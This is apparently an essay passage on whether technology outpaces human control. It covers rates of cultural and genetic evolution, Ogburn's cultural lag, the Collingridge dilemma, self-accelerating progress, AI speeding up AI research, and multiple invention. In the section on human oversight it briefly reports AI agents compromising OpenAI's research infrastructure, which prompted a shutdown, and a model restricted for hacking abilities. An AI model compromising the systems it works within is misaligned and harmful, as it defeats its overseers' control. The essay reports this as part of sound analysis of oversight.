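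Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of animals. Biologists had studied these populations because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, so the animals were likely to be fast-evolving. They also have generations of about a year. Perreault objected, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), that the useful comparison is with a species that has generations as long as ours, not with short-lived moths and snails. Armand Leroi, one of Lambert's co-authors, agreed that even the slowest-changing objects in the study change faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison, arguing that a song that inspires other songs also has a "generation" of about a year.

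Perreault's fitted lines imply that over fifty years artefacts should change only about three times as fast as a typical animal. A team that picked unusually fast-changing animals could easily find no difference. So artefacts can change faster than animals in general even if songs and cars change only as fast as the quickest animals.

Much of modern culture also stays close to where it started. Cosmos' *Modern culture isn't evolving that quickly* reports that Lambert's team attributes this to "some constraining force". Leroi's example is guitar rock, which fades when listeners have had too much of it and returns when it sounds fresh again. The years differ, but the long-run average barely moves. The medical articles similarly covered much the same general subjects as they had fifty years earlier, although treatments had developed rapidly. The study therefore shouldn't be read as showing that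 medicine stood still, since the subjects doctors write about can stay the same while the treatments they can offer change substantially.

Lambert's team had no data on computers or mobile phones, which Leroi expected to be changing very fast compared with any animal. Neither study measured the machines that people worry about. Together, the studies make it hard to believe that everything people produce changes very quickly, but they can't rule out that a few important technologies do.

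### How far culture outran genes

Perreault returned to the subject using a different measure, the amount of land a species occupies. *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, estimates how long humans would have taken to spread across the world if they had depended on genetic change alone, as other mammals mostly do.

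Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* describes how Perreault mapped where nearly 6,000 species of land mammal live and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. Perreault then modeled how the size of a group's territory relates to three signs of how much it has evolved: its age, the number of species in it and the variety of their body sizes. Perreault used these relationships to estimate how old and how varied an ordinary group of mammals would have to be to cover as much land as humans do, about 51 million square miles. The group would need roughly 88 million years, compared with about 300,000 for humans. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that the group would have split into some 2,200 species, whereas humans spread as a single species.

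The figure of 88 million is less certain than it sounds, because it comes from the edge of what the data cover. Humans occupy as much land as all other mammals put together, so no group in the data has a larger territory. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, humans would still have spread about thirty times faster than an ordinary mammal. The method measures only how exceptional humans are and does not isolate the cause. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the work, thinks that culture was probably a key to human success, but cautions that the explanation could instead be social cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these.

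Human adaptation was faster than genetic evolution, but it depended on social rules as well as tools. People spread by inventing clothes and shelters, and also by learning where to find food and by organising themselves differently. In Perreault's account, cooperative norms also contributed. This matters for the question of control because a determinist can't attribute all of the speed to tools.

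Waring and Wood (2025), in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, make the same case more generally, and they define culture so that it includes norms and institutions as well as technology. They borrow an equation from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S / G

The change in a trait (ΔZ) depends on how faithfully it is passed on (h²), how strongly selection favours some variants (S), and the time between generations (G). For human genes, G is the time it takes to grow up and have children, while for culture it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. People can also choose whom to learn from, which makes selection stronger. So people often solve a problem through culture before genes can respond, as they did with eyeglasses for poor sight.

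Waring and Wood expect people to depend more and more on hospitals, schools and governments, which sounds a little like Butler's worry about machines. But according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, they warn against treating cultural evolution as inevitable and count legal codes among the things that adapt far faster than genes.

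### Machines against institutions

Technology does change faster than human genes, but for the question of control, the relevant comparison is with institutions. When cars became common, towns put up traffic lights and governments made drivers take tests, and neither measure required people to evolve.

Thomas Currie and Ruth Mace made a similar comparison in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions* (2014). They took 28 traits from a database of traditional societies, 112 of them Bantu-speaking societies in Africa and 100 Austronesian-speaking ones in south-east Asia and the Pacific. They used family trees of the languages, which showed how the societies were related, to work out the smallest number of times each trait must have changed. In both regions, norms and institutions changed more than traits tied to the environment, such as crops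 and dwellings. Among the Bantu-speaking societies, roofing materials changed about 5 times and the organisation of households 39 times.

This result counts against any general rule that institutions change more slowly than technology. But it is weak evidence against worries about industrial machinery, because people have little reason to change a thatched roof that already keeps the rain out. Currie and Mace's explanation is that people can easily see when a roof leaks, so bad roofs don't last, but it is hard to tell whether one inheritance rule works better than another, and the best rule may differ from person to person. Institutions may therefore change often partly because nobody can be sure which ones work. That is less comforting than the result itself, because controlling a technology requires changes that fix the problem.

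The classic argument about industrial society comes from William Ogburn, who proposed in 1922 that material things usually change first and that the customs and laws adapted to them follow after a delay, which he called *cultural lag*. He tried to measure this lag in the law on workplace injuries. Before industry, when tools were simple and accidents few, it was reasonable to leave an injured worker to sue whoever was at fault. Machines made accidents common, but the courts had developed defences that let employers avoid paying, for instance by showing that another worker had caused the injury.

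Ogburn estimated that by 1870 about 3,500 men were dying each year in American industrial jobs. He judged that the country had needed workers' compensation, which pays the injured without a lawsuit, since some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states didn't have it until about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. Ogburn estimated 300,000 deaths between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rate of his own day applied throughout.

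The starting date is the weak part of Ogburn's measurement. He could look up when a law passed, but he had to judge when the country began to need it, and a critic with different politics might choose 1840 or 1900. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's long popularity, records that critics soundly attacked the idea for this subjectivity.

Ogburn's own facts also suggest that the delay had little to do with any natural limit on how fast institutions can change. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain and France in the 1890s, although they had the same kinds of machines. In the United States, courts struck down several early laws. Once the obstacles gave way, the number of states with a general compensation law in force rose from none before 1910 to 40 by 1920. American institutions could change within a decade, but for a long time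 people with power over them didn't want them to, or didn't agree on how. This political obstacle to control is serious, but it varies from country to country, which a law of technology would not.

### The Collingridge dilemma as a race

Cultural lag is the delay before a society adapts to a new technology. The Collingridge dilemma explains why this delay can be so harmful. By the time people know what is wrong with a technology, in David Collingridge's words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

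The condition for staying in control can be written as a race:

D + R < E

D is the time until people discover a harm, R is the time their institutions need to respond, and E is the time until the technology is too entrenched to change at a bearable cost. None of the three involves genes or the rate at which arrowheads get longer, so Perreault's and Lambert's measurements could be accurate and still leave all three unknown.

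Faster technology does not automatically lose the race for society either. A product that spreads in one year instead of twenty will entrench itself sooner, which shortens E. But it may also shorten D, because a million users find faults that a hundred would miss. Speed is most dangerous when harms take a fixed time to show themselves, as some diseases do, or when R has a floor, such as the time it takes to win an election or settle a case in court. (Norbert Wiener's worry that a machine may act faster than its operator can react is about a much shorter delay, within a single use of the machine.)

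Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology moves faster than law. The two overlap, but faster law-making solves only part of Collingridge's problem, because even a parliament that could pass any law overnight, and so had an R close to zero, would not know in the early years which law to pass.

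Industrial accidents show what happens when a society adapts too slowly to a technology. By 1915 railways and steel mills were so entrenched that no American state could have given them up. The states still had some control, because they could give employers a reason to prevent injuries by changing who paid for them. In a group of iron and steel plants that Ogburn cites, the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, though he added that compensation laws were not the only cause. This correction came half a century late, after decades of avoidable deaths. Society could survive the delay because the harm came one accident at a time. If a technology's first serious failure were irreversible, correction after the same delay would come too late.

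One historical case can't establish whether technology usually changes faster than institutions do. Ogburn chose workers' compensation because enough data existed to test his idea on it, and he listed other examples without trying to prove them. He still made a bold prediction that if material culture changed faster and faster, lags would accumulate faster than societies could clear them, until people perhaps changed their institutions wholesale in a revolution. That prediction requires technical change to keep accelerating, not just to be faster than genetic change or sometimes faster than changes in the law.

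## Whether technical progress accelerates by feeding on itself

The American historian Henry Adams argued before Ogburn that technical change keeps getting faster. He proposed a "law of acceleration" in *The Education of Henry Adams*, an autobiography he circulated privately in 1907. Adams used coal to measure progress, and estimated that the useful power people got from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Because engines improved, a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage must have grown roughly 16 to 21 times.

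Adams theorized that the forces of nature captured people, much as a large mass attracts a small one, and he thought people were wrong to suppose that they had captured the forces. But he expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, so he did not equate acceleration with losing control.

Langdon Winner objected in 1977 that ordinary social changes explain the same figures. The population was growing, cities were expanding and settlers were filling the American frontier, all of which increased the demand for fuel. Winner is right that coal output figures alone can't show why output grew. But population growth can't be the main cause, since even America's population grew only about four and a half times in those sixty years. Cities and the frontier probably explain more, but railways and steam-powered factories contributed to the growth of both, so the social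 and technical causes are hard to separate.

Adams's figures also show acceleration only in a weak sense. Something that doubles every ten years grows by increasing amounts, but always at about 7 per cent a year. Acceleration in the stronger sense would require the doubling time to shrink.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and so helped to produce the fuel for more steam engines. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on loops of this kind in an essay of 2001, "The Law of Accelerating Returns". Its simplest version has two equations:

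V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

W is the world's stock of technical knowledge, V is the power of its tools (Kurzweil had computers in mind), and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first equation means that more knowledge makes better tools, and the second that better tools produce new knowledge faster. Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, which is exponential growth:

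W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil then let the resources spent on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, at a rate g. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where k is the growth rate of knowledge at the start. Suppose knowledge at first grows fast enough to double in ten years, and spending also doubles every ten years. After thirty years knowledge will have grown about 1,100 times. With constant spending it would have grown eight times.

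The derivation is sound, so any doubts have to be about the assumptions:

- Tools gain power in direct proportion to knowledge.
- New knowledge arrives in direct proportion to the power of the tools, and nothing slower, such as human thought or a clinical trial, holds it back.
- Discoveries do not get harder to make as more of them are made.
- When one kind of technology reaches its physical limits, another takes over.
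- In the faster version, people go on spending exponentially more.

Kurzweil had evidence for the fourth assumption. He plotted how much computing a thousand dollars bought during the twentieth century, and the amount kept rising as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from about three years before 1950 to about one year by the end of the century, which is acceleration in the stronger sense.

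This is good evidence about the price of computing. It is little evidence about W, because nobody has measured the world's knowledge, and the result depends heavily on how W and V are related. If the power of tools rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, knowledge would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The last assumption, about growth in spending on computers, matters most to a determinist. That spending grows because companies and governments decide to spend more, so the faster version of the law depends on continuing human decisions.

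### The adjacent possible

Brian Arthur's idea that inventors combine existing technologies suggests another way for progress to feed on itself. The more items there are, the more combinations people can try. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and several colleagues turned the idea into an equation, which they applied to economic history in *Explaining Technology* (2023):

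M(t+1) = M(t) + P · Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

M is the number of kinds of goods. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and the sum runs over every possible i. The weight αᵢ is the share of those combinations that are plausible, and P is the chance that a plausible combination yields something valuable.

In a simple case of the equation, P is 1 and αᵢ is 0.1 to the power i, so one item in ten is worth modifying, one pair in a hundred is worth combining, and so on. The sum then reduces to 1.1 to the power M, minus 1. A step adds about 1.6 items when there are 10, 5.7 when there are 20, and 44 when there are 40. Starting from 10 items, the total reaches only 36 after six steps, then 67 after the seventh, 666 after the eighth, and a 28-digit number after the ninth.

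The model therefore produces a very long period in which little happens, followed by an explosion, even though nothing about the inventors or their society changes. Koppl, Kauffman and their colleagues concluded that the Industrial Revolution was "inevitable" and needed no special cultural or institutional cause, which is close to the autonomy thesis.

The economist Arthur Diamond, in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026), objects that the fit with history comes from how they chose the numbers. They set P at 0.0006, and their only evidence for that value is that it works. They also set αᵢ to zero for combinations of more than four items, because otherwise the totals soon grow too large. Diamond replies that even a pencil has five basic parts. That example is not decisive, since a manufacturer could fix the eraser to its metal band first and then treat the two as one part. But a model with several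 adjustable numbers can reproduce a curve as simple as this one without being true.

A related problem is that the equation implies infinitely many goods within a finite time. The modellers accept this and say their model would stop applying before then. Diamond also doubts that the number of kinds of goods measures technical knowledge. Henry Ford's assembly line was an important piece of knowledge but produced identical cars, and the iPhone replaced a phone, a music player and a camera.

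Diamond's main complaint is that the model leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. P and the weights are fixed, so it makes no difference whether inventors persevere, whether anyone funds them, or whether the state rewards or imprisons them. Human agency disappears "not by observation or argument, but by assumption". Koppl and his colleagues concede that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China. Diamond points out that bad enough institutions could reduce P to zero, which would prevent the explosion.

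This seems right, and it is enough to defeat the claim of inevitability. Diamond's positive case is weaker. He tells stories about people such as Josiah Wedgwood, Wilbur Wright and Steve Jobs, whose determination got things made. The stories show that individuals can change when and where an invention appears, but not that nobody else would have produced it later. That depends on how close their rivals were.

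### Ideas that get harder to find

In the combinatorial model, every invention makes the next one easier. But invention could instead get harder if earlier inventors have already made the easy discoveries. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity, which they defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it.

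Computer chips are the most striking case because they are the best example of smooth exponential progress. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had not risen. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, and the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Crop yields and medicine showed similar patterns.

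A technology can improve steadily without driving its own progress. The chip industry kept to its schedule because companies hired more and more people to keep it there, and progress would have slowed if they had stopped.

Later work mostly supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is contested. Michael Park and colleagues reported in 2023 that scientific papers and patents had become less likely to displace the work they built on. Critics have since argued that much of this decline comes from database records with missing references. Diamond disputes Kauffman's claim that each new thing halves the wait for the next, citing Park's study and several economists who think innovation is slowing.

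The following equation, a standard one in the economics of growth, helps to reconcile these findings with Kurzweil's:

growth rate of A = k · S · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. If people do all the research and S is constant, the growth rate falls for any β above zero. If machines do the research and their effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes k · A^(1−β). If β is below 1, this rate keeps rising. If β is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's simple case. If β is above 1, the rate falls even though the machines keep improving.

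The figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply a β of about 0.2 for chips, whose density grew 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell nearly 7 per cent. For the whole American economy, β is about 3. Whether technical progress can accelerate itself may therefore depend on the technology, and on whether anything other than people can do the research. The statistician I. J. Good raised the possibility of non-human research in 1965, when he imagined a machine that could design better machines.

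### What happens when AI helps to build AI

AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, so outsiders can try to measure this feedback loop. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working for eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

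METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause it.

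Readers have to take part of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

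1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how good the algorithms are. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
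3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The boost from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and by now it may need to be about tenfold.

The third step is the finding of Bloom and his colleagues, applied to a single company. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, gives a more cautious estimate. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers only coding, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's, but the gap between two and ten shows how much the estimates depend on the analyst's choice of model.

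A rise in the rate of progress could be a one-off step. Progress feeds on itself only if faster progress produces AI that speeds progress up again. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, but he is less sure of the second. The pace of research has doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later. He now considers a runaway "intelligence explosion" more likely, but still "far from inevitable".

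*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is a serious finding, but a year is short compared with the periods Adams and Bloom studied. Chip researchers sustained exponential growth for decades while the cost of each doubling rose.

The speed-up also surprised informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If specialists can misjudge a single year by this much, foresight is already a weak way to control AI development.

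### Whether people are still in the loop

So far AI has mostly sped up human work in AI research without replacing it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Figures published in September by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggest the same. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

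OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where the agents perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

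AI can automate some research tasks more fully than others, which limits how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project used to take a researcher ten days, and AI now does all of it except one day of judging results and choosing what to try next. However fast the AI becomes, the project will still take at least a day, so it can go at most ten times faster. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

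A human bottleneck offers some protection, because people still make the decisions that matter most, but that protection is fragile. A company that wants to go faster has an obvious reason to hand those decisions to AI too. Even if it doesn't, the same researchers will have to supervise several times as much work, and they may have too little time to notice what is going wrong.

People could certainly still stop the process in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put further restrictions on one model, Astra, that might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models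 fell by another 59 per cent, but researchers moved enough work to other models to make up about 85 per cent of the reduction. The company could correct a particular system quickly without much slowing its research as a whole.

In the race described earlier, self-feeding progress mainly shortens E, the time before a technology is too entrenched to change. It can also make D, the time needed to discover a problem, too long for the discovery to be useful. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so this delay in detection may have done no harm.

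Estimates of how long people have differ widely. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Ege Erdil co-wrote an essay arguing that the full automation of the economy is inevitable, but he does not expect it soon. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date. Fourteen years would be ample time to write and revise laws, although American states took about three times as long to adopt workers' compensation after, in Ogburn's view, it became necessary.

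## Whether inventions come in a fixed order

Fast progress does not have to follow a fixed path, since people who invent quickly might still invent different things. Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that there is such a path, at least for the technology of production. A society can reach the steam-mill only by way of the hand-mill, he thought, and nuclear power only by way of electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, but he offered three pieces of evidence:

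- *Simultaneous invention*: several people often make the same invention at about the same time, as if they were all working along one frontier of knowledge.
- *No leaps ahead*: nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700.
- *Predictability*: many scientists would be willing to forecast, in general terms, what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

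Predictability is weak evidence, because a forecast supports a fixed order only if it comes true, and Heilbroner himself cited a catalogue of failed ones. The absence of leaps is better evidence. Heilbroner explained it by arguing that people can't build what nobody yet understands, and that understanding is not enough without skill and industry. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. Other industries also have to be able to supply the parts, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

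These constraints only partly fix the order of inventions. A steamboat needs a boat and a steam engine, so it must come last of the three, but either the boat or the engine can come first. This rules out four of the six possible orders. With thousands of inventions, prerequisites rule out almost every conceivable order, but an enormous number remain possible.

Heilbroner claimed only a "roughly ordered progression", and only for societies that want to develop this kind of technology. He also accepted that rewards and policies affect where people apply the technology. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but the system took hold in America, where it had government support, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

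### How often people make the same invention

People have tried harder to count simultaneous inventions than any other part of Heilbroner's evidence. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, mostly from histories of science, and the sociologist Robert Merton had about 260 by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton noted that people had been independently rediscovering the importance of such cases for at least a century and a half.

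The length of such a list depends on what counts as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because they thought Cesalpino's and Harvey's contributions were too different. But they counted Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years apart, as independent discoverers of the principle of hydrostatics. They also credited the flying machine to both Samuel Langley and the Wright brothers, although Langley's full-sized aircraft crashed on launch.

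A list of repeated inventions also can't show how common repetition is, because it leaves out everything that people invented only once. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, avoided this by starting with about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, which he took from a Wikipedia timeline, and then looking for rivals to each. He found:

- 72 inventions (38 per cent) that more than one person or team completed or nearly completed;
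- 33 more (17 per cent) for which somebody else had made a serious attempt or described a workable idea;
- about 85 (45 per cent) with no independent rival that he could find.

Potter defined multiples generously. He counted the transistor as one because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar device in 1926, though Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one. The patent scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams independently invent almost all significant new technologies at about the same time. Even with his generous definition, Potter found a much smaller share than that.

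Major inventions are also unusual. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of ordinary papers and patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02 per cent of successful applications from the period. In academic science, the chance that somebody else reaches the result first seems to be 2 or 3 per cent per project.

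That figure comes partly from a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, which Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* cites as evidence that multiple discovery is everywhere. More than 60 per cent of the scientists in the survey said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. The two readings are compatible, because a scientist who runs a 2.5 per cent risk of being beaten on each of forty projects has about a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

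Clancy thinks that important problems attract many more people, and he has good evidence from biology, where the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Having more people work on a problem makes rediscovery much more likely. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2.5 per cent a year, it is more likely than not to be still missing after twenty years. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, the probability that it is still missing falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that central discoveries would probably be made by somebody else, but that more minor ones might not be. The discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

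Merton also noted a gap in the lists, since historians rarely know how many people worked on a problem and failed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model that allows for these failures. In it, a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples will have one hand on them, 184 will have two, 61 will have three and 19 will have more, but another 368 will have none. The psychologist Dean Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers, that this kind of model predicts the proportions of double, triple and larger multiples in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's.

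Kelly uses Simonton's work to argue that inventors are interchangeable, but Simonton concluded that the advance of science and technology is "to a large measure indeterminate". If chance produces multiples, in which several people independently make the same discovery, it must also produce many complete failures, in which nobody makes it. Someone can still make a missed discovery later, however, so the model counts against a fixed timetable more than against eventual discovery.

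### Inventors who could not hear of each other

According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, when a discovery is made only once, it is usually because a second discoverer gave up on hearing that somebody else had succeeded. This surely happens, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a discovery made once supports it as much as one made twice. A fair test needs cases in which the inventors could not have heard of each other.

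Kelly describes a case from the Second World War, when secrecy separated the teams working on nuclear energy. Six of them independently worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. But the teams shared some knowledge, because German chemists had announced the splitting of uranium before the war and physicists everywhere had read about it. The teams' formulas were much the same, but only two teams used theirs in experimental work, and one of those built the bomb.

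Longer isolation seems to produce more divergence. Clancy cites research showing that the titles of scientific papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike during the First World War. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had puzzled him for twenty years, and found that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

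Kelly makes his boldest claim about the continents, which were separated the longest. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also developed 22 of them. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the order is obvious, since weaving requires thread. But pottery also came before metalwork each time, although metalworkers do not strictly need pots. Kelly concludes that "the large-scale outlines of technology's course are predetermined". The essay on automation that Ege Erdil co-wrote relies on similar parallels.

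The correlations are less impressive than they look. Troeng's list contains only innovations that arose in at least three regions, so it leaves out anything invented on only one continent, which a sceptic would want to count. A high correlation can also arise when only the order of a few broad eras is fixed. Suppose 52 inventions fall into four eras of 13, and the eras come in the same order on every continent, but the order of inventions within each era is random. The rank correlation between two continents would average about 0.94. Kelly's figures are therefore good evidence that stone tools come before farming and farming before metal, but weak evidence for any finer order.

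Kelly thinks that the electric light bulb was inevitable but Edison's version was not, and he does not claim that specific designs come in a fixed order. Historians have found 23 people who invented some kind of incandescent bulb before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people might think of the same possibility. Only about a tenth of them see how it could work, a tenth of those settle the details, and usually one inventor is left by the time a product succeeds.

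### Wheels, gears and concrete

Ogburn thought people had probably invented the wheel only once. In 1946 the archaeologist Gordon Ekholm described small clay animals from ancient Mexico that rolled on wheels and axles. Their makers had no contact with the Old World, so the wheel is another case of multiple invention. But before the Spanish arrived, Mesoamericans never used wheels for transport and relied on porters and canoes to carry their goods.

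The usual explanation is that they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart. This is probably part of the reason, and mountains and forests would also have made carts less useful, but the explanation is incomplete because people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. A society had the idea of the wheel for centuries without using it as Europeans and Asians did. Heilbroner's argument allows for this, since he distinguished between discovering a machine and putting it to work, but it is evidence against the view that an invention forces its own adoption.

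Technology can also go backwards. In 1901 divers recovered the remains of a Greek geared device, more than 2,000 years old, from a shipwreck near the island of Antikythera. At least 30 of its bronze gears survive. In 2006 Tony Freeth and colleagues published X-ray scans showing that it predicted eclipses and reproduced the Moon's uneven motion across the sky. The next known devices of comparable complexity are the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe.

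The device had some successors. Judith Field and Michael Wright studied a Byzantine sundial from around the sixth century with a simple geared calendar, and the scholar al-Biruni described a similar calendar some five hundred years later. People also melted down old bronze, so more machines may have existed than survive. But even if the craft continued, it did not produce the mechanical clock for over a thousand years.

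Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set under water, and used concrete for the 43-metre dome of the Pantheon. After the western empire fell, builders stopped using it on that scale, although a surviving book by the Roman architect Vitruvius listed the main ingredients. The engineer John Smeaton worked out how to make a good underwater mortar again in the 1750s, and Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement in 1824. Modern concrete mostly descends from their work and differs chemically from the Roman kind. In 2023, researchers were still discovering how the Romans made their concrete. Linda Seymour and colleagues argued that year that the Romans had mixed in quicklime while it was hot, leaving lumps of lime that could later seal cracks.

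A determinist can point out that people did build complicated clockwork and large concrete domes again, and that knowledge is much harder to lose now that copies exist all over the world. But "inevitable" has to allow for delays of more than a thousand years. Shorter delays are probably common. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on one example, the maser, which was the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

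### Path dependence

Even when an invention appears at the expected time, chance may decide which version people adopt. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on small early events that later steps reinforce. Brian Arthur, who also theorized that new technologies arise by combining existing ones, used an urn model to show how this could happen when two technologies compete.

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, then repeats the process. Each added ball represents a customer who chooses one of two technologies, so under this rule customers tend to choose what others have chosen.

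1. On the first draw, the chance of red is 1/2. If it comes up, the urn holds two reds and one white.
2. The chance of red is now 2/3. If it comes up again, there are three reds and one white.
3. The chance of red is now 3/4.

The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 25 per cent, which is twice the chance of three heads in a row with a fair coin. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, so they settle down. They can settle at any value, and nobody can predict which from the starting position alone.

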